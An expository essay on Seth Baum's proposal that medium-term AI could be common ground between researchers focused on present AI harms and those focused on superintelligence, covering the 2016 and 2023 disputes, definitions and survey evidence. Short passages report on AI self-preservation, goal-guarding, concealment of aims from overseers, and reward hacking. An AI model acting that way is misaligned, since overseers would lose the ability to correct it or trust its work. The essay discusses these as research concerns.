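# Medium-term AI issues as common ground between near-term and long-term AI concerns

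## The dispute between near-term and long-term AI concerns

Researchers, companies and governments have disagreed for more than a decade about which effects of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. Some prioritise the harms of existing systems, such as discrimination by automated decisions or the loss of jobs, while others prioritise the dangers of far more capable future systems, including human extinction. In 2020 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, proposed that the period in between, the medium term, could matter to both camps. The dispute intensified again in 2023.

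Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Algorithmic bias is systematic error that disadvantages one group, often because the system learned from data that reflected existing prejudice. Kate Crawford (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants, and twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk as it was black defendants. Outsiders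 could not find out why, because the company that made the software kept its formulas secret.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the two camps futurists and presentists. Futurists hold that attention should go to "radically transformative long-term AI", and presentists that it should go to "existing and near-term AI". These are claims about priority, so a presentist can grant that superintelligence is possible and a futurist can grant that bias is a serious wrong. Baum called the division a generalisation, since some experts accept both claims.

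### From Good to Bostrom

The futurist worry is almost as old as the field. In a 1965 essay, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Baum quotes. Good nevertheless wrote in the same essay that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

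Early AI researchers expected to build human-level machines soon, but they did not succeed. During the period of disappointment known as the AI winter, most of the field turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. "Mainstream" AI came to mean this work, together with a distaste for grand predictions. Baum dates the presentist camp to this change in professional habits among computer scientists.

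The argument revived in the 2010s because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced sudden gains in practical systems, and because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out the reasoning that the book made familiar. Almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily more benevolent. Whatever its final goal, a capable machine has reason to preserve itself, gather resources and keep its goal from being changed, because these all help it achieve that goal. It also has reason to hide its aims for as long as people could still stop it. Its makers may therefore have no second chance if they don't get its goals right beforehand. This reasoning includes no prediction of when such machines will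 be built.

### The objections of 2015 and 2016

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. In *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, Garling (2015) asked him for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng said that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, through some technology nobody had yet heard of, but that he ignored the prospect for the same reason he ignored overpopulation on Mars. People had never set foot there, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" Ng accepted that the bad outcome might happen but denied that anyone in 2015 knew enough to do something about it. Two years later, he repeated the comparison in remarks reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), and added that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious issue, the displacement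 of workers.

Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", above all the sexism and racism that developers were building into systems that sort and judge people. This distraction concerned her more than whether early work on superintelligence could succeed. In a passage that Boing Boing excerpted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom an artificial predator was perhaps the biggest threat left, but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". That October, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) argued that fears of future AI were also drawing researchers away from the risks of deployed systems.

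Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the dispute with data. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by AI Impacts, reports that in March 2016 the field's main American association sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, all researchers with long records. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable future, and concluded in an article that September that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

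Oren Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive and concluded from their answers that it was not a threat. In November 2016, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They quoted Bostrom's statement that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument" of his book. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Bostrom thought that the experts he had polled put too little probability on late dates. Unlike Etzioni, he had also asked about harm. More than half of those who replied to his poll of the hundred most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

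Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic. To rebut Bostrom, a critic has to show that superintelligence is impossible, that it would be harmless, or that work on it now is useless. A majority answering "more than 25 years" shows none of these. The twenty respondents who answered "never" did reject one of Bostrom's premises, but the other sixty expected superintelligence to arrive. Etzioni needed something like Ng's premise that nobody can usefully prepare so far ahead, but his survey's only question was not about that. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, later used the exchange as their example of two camps talking past each other. On their reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was at the time. In a short reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who likened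 Bostrom to Donald Trump, stood by his call for data, and left the rest to be settled by later events.

### What each side wanted from AI

Baum (2016) first called for peace between the two camps in a short piece published in the middle of this exchange, two weeks after Etzioni's article. His longer 2018 paper diagnoses the dispute. He based the diagnosis on reading the two camps' work and dealing with them, without a survey or interviews, so it is best taken as an informed observer's sketch.

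According to Baum, some futurists want above all to build a general intelligence. They accept that their work may have little practical use for years because they are pursuing what one of them, Shane Legg, called the "grand dream" of the field. Many of them also believe that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow skill and needs its own research.

Other futurists come to AI from ethics. If all human lives count equally, then future lives arguably count too, and there may be far more of them than there are people alive today. An event that could end civilisation or permanently change its course then outweighs nearly everything else, even if it is improbable and centuries away. These futurists care about AI only because it might cause such an event, and they weigh it against nuclear war and global warming. Baum conceded that this ranking can seem harsh. Racial bias in sentencing ruins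 lives now but may have little effect on the distant future, so it ranks lower. He found it ironic that the principle of equality behind this ranking also underlies opposition to racial bias.

Most AI researchers were presentists because they wanted to work on real systems and found talk of distant ones untestable. They also remembered the field's cycles of hype and collapse and feared, as the computer scientist Nils Nilsson put it, "losing our respectability". These reasons had little to do with ethics, and many researchers regarded the social effects of their work as someone else's responsibility. Crawford and others like her also focused on existing systems, but out of concern for the people those systems were already hurting. Policymakers, who also prefer to deal with present problems, were receptive to them. Each camp thus included some people who cared mainly about society and some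 who cared mainly about the technology, so Baum thought the socially minded people in both could work together.

### The letters of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, the dispute moved from opinion pages to mass petitions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers; failing that, governments should impose one. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks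 to distinguish synthetic media from real, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. By early May it had counted more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

The institute's list of supporting research began with "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objecting that the letter's sensible proposals, such as watermarking, were lost in "fearmongering and AI hype". They blamed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, for turning attention to imaginary digital minds. They called for regulation that would make companies disclose when media are synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility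 for their products' outputs. They also wanted an end to exploitative labour practices and a say for the people most affected by AI, such as gig workers, artists and the workers who filter disturbing output. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the statement, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which was an overstatement. In it, the institute had asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and had proposed watermarking, a remedy for synthetic media. But the letter did not address the exploitation of workers or the taking of data, and its central demand applied only to systems that did not yet exist. The institute replied to such criticism the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023),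 where its staff listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as harms that concerned them, and described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive". Despite the hostility, both sides wanted watermarks, more regulation, and developers held responsible for the harm they cause. They disagreed about the pause, and about whether the problem was what the machines might become or how companies were behaving.

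On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, regulator or other measure. Its organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted signatories to see how many others shared that concern. More than 350 people signed, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were among those urged to stop in the March letter. In the press release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for confronting the risk of extinction while also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation, but the statement itself does not mention immediate risks.

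### Ethics and safety

By this time many people no longer described the dispute as one about time. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, had already described a split between teams working on AI ethics, who dealt with privacy and bias, and teams working on alignment. The labels were still unsettled. ITPro Today, in *Doomsday to Utopia*, noted that "AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, a problem Baum had listed among presentist concerns. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who admitted in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought AI ethics and AI safety were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

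The communities had different origins. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety has older roots in problems of control theory, but many of its members came from circles that wanted to reduce existential risk. AI ethics therefore studied mostly deployed systems and AI safety mostly future ones, and when the letter and the reply came out within days of each other, each seemed to represent a whole field. Emily Bender, a co-author of the reply, rejected the idea of a "schism" between the two as ahistorical, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted. Their separate origins support her view, since a schism is a split within a group that was once united.

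However, the time horizon people focus on only loosely matches the research community they belong to. Ng and Etzioni were presentists, but they argued as AI builders who thought the alarm was premature, and they did not base their case on fairness or accountability. Likewise, futurists who simply want to build AGI do not belong with the AI safety community, whose members mostly fear what careless builders might do. The subjects also do not divide neatly by time. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias will persist for the foreseeable future, and that failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. By 2024 Häggström wanted to drop the term "long-term" because many leading experts had come to expect the decisive breakthrough within years.

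Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the deeper problem is the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which conflate four separate choices: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A researcher can combine these in ways that fit neither camp, for example by asking whether today's algorithms could make an injustice permanent. "Presentist" and "futurist" are therefore best reserved for views about which AI deserves attention, and "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for two research communities. Members of these communities often, but by no means always, hold the views that outsiders expect of them.

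## What the medium term is and why both sides might care about it

The medium term is the period between the AI that exists now and AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Few researchers gave it separate attention before 2019, and those who did defined its borders differently. The borders matter because Baum's proposal is about the AI that falls between them, which presentists and futurists could both consider important.

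### Three definitions

The first definition came from a project at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) observed that most writing on the effects of AI fell into two clusters, one on applications that already raise legal and social problems and the other on existential risk. It used the scale of AI's effects to define the medium term between them. Current AI advises or replaces an existing decision-maker, such as a driver, a doctor, a court or a company board. Medium-term AI might perform a familiar function on such a scale that the people who used to decide lose their power. It might also steer outcomes that no single actor controls now, such as those of a market or the international system, or do things that nobody does now. The possibilities listed include an AI that coordinates economic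 activity on a larger scale than any firm, and one that takes over parts of legislating, administering or judging.

Human control marks the upper limit of the medium term in this definition. Medium-term AI is not "self-directed or independently volitional", and people still largely develop and deploy it. Parson and his co-authors expected such systems to bring disruption as well as great benefits.

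Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, considered this a reasonable definition for studying governance but doubted both borders. AI arguably already operates on a large scale, and superintelligence would not necessarily escape human control, since much futurist work is about how to keep it. His own interest was in the quarrel between the camps, so he looked at how they argue. He listed six dimensions that could separate the near term from the long term:

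- calendar years
- how feasible the AI is
- how certain anyone can be about it
- how capable it is
- how large its effects are
- how urgent the problems are

Presentists tend to appeal to feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists tend to appeal to capability and effects. Baum therefore defined the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability. Near-term AI already exists, or its developers have a clear path to building and deploying it without a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI is everything in between.

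These definitions contain no dates. The American air force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s, and Baum imagined one that still carried today's algorithms at the end of its service. Those algorithms would still be near-term AI, because they were already feasible when he wrote. AGI would be long-term AI even if someone built it next year. The two categories can also overlap. If existing techniques were enough for AGI, it would be both near-term and long-term AI, and there would be no medium term. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts these definitions and allows for such an overlap. What counts as near-term AI also changes over time. Baum was writing from the standpoint of 2019 and 2020, and a system that needed a breakthrough then may be an ordinary product now.

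A few months before Baum's paper appeared, Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticised writers for mixing dimensions in this way, defining "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is. Baum knew that his definitions also mixed dimensions, but he accepted some imprecision about dates to stay close to how people in the dispute talk.

Prunkl and Whittlestone preferred to keep their four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity) separate and to treat each as a sliding scale. "Near-term" might describe the AI's capabilities or its impacts on society, while certainty and extremity are reasons for choosing one problem over another. On this account, the medium term can refer to medium-term impacts or to intermediate capabilities. Their example of medium-term impacts was what different sectors might look like in 5 to 10 years if current trends continued.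 Intermediate capabilities are more advanced than today's but well short of AGI. Prunkl and Whittlestone described their own research as mostly about the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities, a combination they thought others had neglected.

The three definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a government used an existing language model to decide every welfare claim in the country. Parson and colleagues might call this medium-term AI, because one system would have displaced thousands of officials. Baum would call it near-term AI, because it needs no breakthrough. Prunkl and Whittlestone would call the capabilities current and then ask how long the impacts will last. Baum's definition is the most useful for the dispute between presentists and futurists, because each border marks something that one of the camps cares about. But under his definition,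 nobody can tell how long the medium term will be without estimating when AGI will arrive.

### Three issues on four dimensions

Particular cases show why it helps to keep the dimensions separate. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and fire on targets, as issues that people call near-term. A newer issue is hacking by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The placements in this table are approximate and do not come from Prunkl and Whittlestone.

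| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentencing software | Existing and simple | Immediate, perhaps lasting | High that courts use it, lower on how to measure its bias | Grave for individuals |
| Autonomous weapons | Partly existing, partly medium-term | Immediate to decades away | Moderate | From single deaths to wars |
| AI agents that break into computer systems | Medium-term in 2020, existing in 2026 | Immediate and over the next few years | High that attacks happen, low on the worst case | Possibly catastrophic |

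The sentencing software looks like the clearest near-term case, yet experts disagree about whether it is fair. Parson and colleagues cite both sides of the argument over ProPublica's investigation, which tested whether the software's errors fell equally on black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the software, replied that its scores had "predictive parity", which means that a high score indicates the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true, because if the two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, an imperfect score that satisfies Northpointe's test will generally fail ProPublica's. The remaining dispute is over which kind of fairness a court owes a defendant, and better data cannot settle it.

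Calling autonomous weapons a "near-term" issue obscures a difference in capabilities. Much of the debate is about whether such weapons can tell enemy fighters from civilians. Baum judged in 2020 that near-term AI could not do this adequately but that medium-term AI might. A campaigner who cares about civilians in today's wars therefore has a reason to follow the development of medium-term AI.

Extremity is the hardest dimension to judge for computer break-ins, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of it. The paper reports a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Each expert estimated only the risks they knew about, over the five years to 2030. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was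 21 per cent if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12 per cent if they took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The category includes biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so these figures are not estimates for hacking agents alone. They may also be too high, because people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled general forecasters do.

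Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the division between the camps came largely from a tension between certainty and extremity. The best-understood problems are seldom the most extreme, so researchers usually have to favour one quality over the other. Computer break-ins by AI agents are fairly high in both. Presentists can care about them because they already happen, and futurists because experts think they could end in catastrophe. If the medium term contains many such problems, Baum's proposal has a good chance of succeeding.

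### The medium-term AI hypothesis

Baum's central claim, which he called the medium-term AI hypothesis, is that at some time between the near term and the long term, AI and the social issues around it will be important by the standards of both presentists and futurists.

The hypothesis has two forms. The empirical form is that actual presentists and futurists consider the medium term important, or would if they thought about it. The normative form is that they ought to, given what they already value. Baum wrote that the empirical form ultimately matters more, since a quarrel ends only when the people in it find common ground. However, he did not survey anyone. He identified what each camp values from its published arguments, then asked whether medium-term AI was likely to have those qualities. His analysis therefore supports at most the normative form, because people often fail to draw the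 conclusions their values imply, especially when doing so would put them on the same side as an opponent.

Presentists could have two reasons to look past the near term. First, the near term has no sharp boundary. The path to building a system can be more or less clear, and a presentist's interest may fade gradually as the path becomes less clear. Second, many presentists care about AI because it affects other issues, such as social justice, armed conflict or transport, and it will continue to affect them beyond the near term. Baum thought that this had to be checked case by case.

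Futurists have reason to care about the medium term because it affects the long term. If the long term begins with AGI, people will design and build AGI during the medium term, and the laws, companies and rivalries of that time will influence how they do it. The years just before AGI should interest futurists most, and earlier years only to the extent that their effects carry forward.

From these reasons Baum derived two ways the hypothesis could be true. One is technological: medium-term AI may resemble near-term AI and also influence AGI. For example, suppose AGI grew out of the same kind of neural network that now screens job applicants. A presentist might study why the network rejected someone and a futurist might study what goal it is optimized for, but both would be studying the same kind of system. The other is social. Medium-term AI may raise the same issues as today's AI, in a society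 that also shapes how AGI is developed. Baum again used autonomous weapons as an example. Armies would still struggle to tell fighters from civilians, and competition over the weapons could contribute to a race to build AGI.

Both routes depend on continuity, meaning how little AI systems and the issues around them change. Baum concluded that if today's techniques and issues largely persist until someone builds AGI, the hypothesis probably holds. This doesn't quite follow, because persistence is enough for presentists, but futurists also need what persists to affect AGI. Unfair tenant-screening software could stay in use for fifty years without affecting how anyone builds AGI or how safe it is. A regulator founded to deal with that software could well affect AGI if it later gained authority over more advanced systems. The argument from continuity therefore works better for institutions, companies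 and techniques than for many of the harms that presentists want to end.

Continuity is also less likely over a long period. Baum allowed for an exception in which AGI needs a single breakthrough that takes many decades, while everything else about AI stays much the same. But he thought a long medium term would more likely bring large changes and a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest presentists and too inconsequential to interest futurists. He added that presentists were unlikely to take an interest if AGI was 500 years away. Baum still counted the medium term as important in its own right, because what happens in a dead zone would matter to the people living through it.

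### When a dead zone appears

Baum drew the possibilities as two sketches. In both, presentist interest falls and futurist interest rises with distance into the future. The curves overlap in one sketch and have a gap between them in the other. He made them roughly exponential but wrote that there was no particular basis for this. The model below illustrates his sketch with equations. Baum gave none, and the numbers are invented.

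Suppose the present is year 0 and AGI arrives in year T. Let presentist interest in year t be exp(−t/a), which equals 1 now and shrinks for later years, more slowly if a is large. Let futurist interest in year t be exp(−(T − t)/b), which is small long before AGI and rises to 1 when AGI arrives. If b is large, futurists care about years well before AGI. Each camp thinks a year is worth working on if its interest in that year is at least h, a threshold between 0 and 1.

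Presentist interest is at least h for all years up to a ln(1/h). Futurist interest is at least h from year T − b ln(1/h) onwards. The two ranges share at least one year only if futurists start no later than presentists stop, which means

T ≤ (a + b) ln(1/h).

If a = 5, b = 8 and h = 0.2, then ln(1/h) is about 1.61. Presentists then care about the next 8 years, futurists care about the last 13 years before AGI, and the limit on T is about 21 years.

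| Year AGI arrives (T) | Presentists care until | Futurists care from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | AGI arrives | Year 0 | Overlap throughout |
| 15 | Year 8 | Year 2 | Overlap from about year 2 to year 8 |
| 40 | Year 8 | Year 27 | Dead zone from about year 8 to year 27 |

Whether the two camps overlap depends on the threshold h as well as on when AGI comes. If each camp works only on years that hold at least half its maximum interest (h = 0.5), the limit falls to about 9 years, and AGI in year 15 also leaves a dead zone. If a tenth is enough (h = 0.1), the limit rises to about 30 years.

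The table describes each year as people see it from year 0. A dead zone from year 8 to year 27 means that nobody in year 0 has much reason to prepare for AI in those years. Presentists may still care about AI in year 10 when it arrives, since year 10 will then be the present.

The model leaves out a good deal. It gives both camps the same T, although they disagree about the date and neither knows it. It makes interest depend only on dates, while Baum's two routes depend on what persists. A treaty signed in year 1 and still in force in year 40 could interest futurists from the start, so that issue would have no dead zone. The model also gives each camp a single level of interest, although someone may care about autonomous weapons in year 20 but not about chatbots that year. Interest in the same years also does not amount to agreement, because two camps can care intensely about the next five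 years and want opposite things from them.

### Later evidence

No published survey appears to have asked presentists and futurists directly how important they find the medium term. The closest thing to a test is a discussion between two groups with opposed views of the long run. One group wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and expected AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. The other, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expected gradual change, as with electricity. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none, as they reported in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The *AI 2027* group accepted that AI would be a broadly normal technology until "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do.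 Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within the decade.

This is encouraging for the empirical form of the hypothesis, but the six people who agreed had set out to find where they agreed. Kapoor and Narayanan were also no longer typical presentists. They had renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology* because, they explained, they were moving away from writing about present-day and near-term impacts. The agreement also depended on a forecast all six shared, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* group only barely agreed with this forecast, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

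A small study suggests that people who are worried about AI and people who are not may disagree more about when it will become dangerous than about how dangerous it will eventually be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the threat from AI debated it and gave estimates. The sceptical and concerned participants remained far apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent respectively. If this holds more widely, the dispute is mainly about the quantity labelled T in the toy model.

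Larger surveys show that many people do not belong clearly to either camp. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements if everyone answered both. Their answers are consistent with concern about AI short of AGI, but Field did not ask about that directly. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied.

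Saeri and colleagues asked experts to consider a five-year horizon, which is similar to the medium term. The organisers chose it because it was near enough for observable trends to guide predictions and far enough away for AI capabilities to leap forward. Under business as usual, the five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Their average scores all lay between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. People in AI ethics have long campaigned about concentrated power and false information, and people in AI safety about dangerous capabilities and races between developers, yet the panel rated these risks almost equally severe over five years. The study did not compare presentists' ratings with futurists', so it does not show whether each group would have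 produced this list.

Evidence from research papers is less favourable to the hypothesis. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, and found that both communities work on inadequate governance, malicious use and the lack of transparency. But 95.4 per cent of the classifiable papers did not engage substantively with the other community or combine its concerns with their own. This evidence is indirect, because the two communities do not coincide with presentists and futurists. It fits the normative form of the hypothesis better than the empirical one, because people can have good reasons to care about the same problem and still work on it separately.

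### Baum's verdicts on four areas

Baum thought it almost obvious that the medium term would be important in its own right, since AI was already important and would probably become more so. It was harder to establish that the medium term would matter to both camps, and he found mixed support for this in four areas, which he chose largely because he knew them. He left out AI techniques because he was not a computer scientist, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper lists them as a subject for future research. His conclusions therefore rest mostly on the social route rather than the technological one.

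Baum found strong support in the case of governance institutions. Governments were setting up bodies to deal with current problems, and since institutions often outlive the circumstances that led to them, some of these might still be operating when AGI arrives. He found the support ambiguous for collective action, meaning cooperation among developers whose separate interests lead to a result that is worse for all. Developers face collective action problems now and may face them again in a race to AGI, but Baum could not say whether regulation, private ownership or voluntary cooperation would solve them.

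For companies, the answer depended on whether research towards AGI also earns short-term profits, which he left open. He called this possibility "AGI profit–R&D synergy". With such synergy, companies would have a financial incentive to pursue AGI whether or not it served the public, and the conflict between profit and public interest that already troubled presentists would concern futurists too. Without it, commercial AI might have little to do with AGI.

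Baum found some support in the case of militaries. Analysts working for the American defence department had already studied AGI, and armed forces were almost certain to keep using AI throughout the medium term. He could not tell whether they would play an important part in building AGI.

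## Why people with different priorities can support the same measures

Presentists and futurists who care about the same years may still want different laws and research, but there are two reasons to think they could often support the same measures. The causal reason is that work on present problems changes long-term outcomes, so futurists should want it done too. The political reason is that people can back the same measure for different reasons. If present work has no lasting effects, the causal argument fails, but the political one could still succeed because nobody has to change their mind about the long term.

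Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, made the causal argument that the two sets of issues are connected. They argued that researchers concerned with the long term should attend to the short term, because policies, research directions and collaborations set up now could significantly affect what happens later. Researchers concerned with the short term could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. This gives the long-term group a reason to work on present problems, while the short-term group gets some useful tools but no reason to work on distant ones. That may be enough, since joint work on present problems requires only the long-term group to change its focus.

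### Norms, laws and expertise that last

In his 2018 paper on reconciling the two camps, Baum proposed that they work together to change the social norms of AI researchers, do technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and make policy that helps with both near-term and long-term AI. He addressed the proposals to the socially minded people in both camps, whom he called "societalists". To show what they could argue together, he rewrote the passage in which Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a scientific achievement, and the neglected problems include a possible existential threat as well as discrimination.

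Baum expected norms to help with long-term concerns because they can outlast the technology that prompted them. If AI researchers come to feel responsible for how their hiring software affects applicants, and that norm lasts until they work on far more capable systems, they will feel responsible for those systems too. Some may also ask whom they are responsible to and conclude, as many futurists did, that this includes future generations. Baum therefore advised starting with issues that AI researchers already take seriously, such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars.

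Baum cited the norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and the slow advance of interdisciplinary research in universities, as evidence that norms last. The comparison is generous to his argument because laws and mass movements enforced the norms against slavery and racism, whereas a professional norm among AI researchers has to withstand high salaries and competition between employers. He gave no example of an engineering profession that kept such a norm through a complete change in its technology.

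One objection to regulating AI by law is that AI changes too fast for laws to keep up. Baum, following the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, suggested writing laws in general terms. A law that tells developers to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society" would still apply after almost any technical advance. But a company could defend almost any design under such a law, and courts would have to work out what it meant. Baum also suggested laws that set up institutions for governing AI. These avoid the problem because the institutions' staff can revise the detailed rules as the technology changes.

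Building expertise in government is a more modest but more plausible route to long-term effects. By the time Baum wrote, disputes over self-driving cars and military robots had already led legal scholars to learn some of the technology. Near-term policy also creates government jobs for people who understand AI, who would then be in place when more advanced systems arrived. Baum pointed to fellowships that temporarily place scientists and engineers in American government, and wanted permanent posts as well. He recognised that industry pays much more, and hoped that stronger norms would persuade some people to accept the lower salary. Some of what these officials learn will soon be out of date, but knowing how to question a company's test results should remain useful for longer.

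### Technical methods that carry over

Baum's example of research that serves both camps was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five co-authors published in 2016. The paper describes five problems that can lead a machine-learning system to cause harm its designer did not intend, often using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot may cause a harmful side effect, such as knocking over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up instead of cleaning it, which is called reward hacking. The other problems are how to supervise a system when people can check only part of its work, how to let it try new actions safely, and how to make it cope with conditions unlike those in its training.

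All of these problems can occur in a household robot, and they could also occur in a superintelligent machine. In an interview that year, which Baum also joined, Amodei said that the distinction between near-term and long-term AI was unnecessary for these problems and that people in both camps had praised the paper. The paper assumed that such problems would persist as AI advanced, and reward hacking has since become a familiar fault in language models, some of which learn to pass a programming test without doing the task.

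Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives interpretability as a second example. At first, researchers wanted models whose decisions people could follow, mainly because of social risks such as unfair treatment. Others now study the inner workings of neural networks to reduce existential risks. Kasirzadeh adds that researchers still have to find out what today's ethical frameworks would need to deal with catastrophes.

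The main reason to doubt this route is that future AI may work quite differently from today's. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, acknowledged this possibility but thought that few people held it as a firm objection to present work, and that policy and research might stay useful longer than critics assume. If the objection is right, it applies more to technical methods than to norms or laws, which depend less on how a system works. There is also a political difficulty, since presentists have reason to ask who will be giving a model its instructions. A technique that makes the model follow its operator more reliably reduces futurists' fear of losing control, but it is just as useful to a landlord who wants to screen out certain tenants.

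### Harms that accumulate

None of these routes gives futurists a reason to care about the harms themselves. A futurist could support a regulator that deals with racial bias without caring about the bias. Kasirzadeh argues that enough of these harms together could lead to an existential catastrophe, which would give futurists a reason to care about them.

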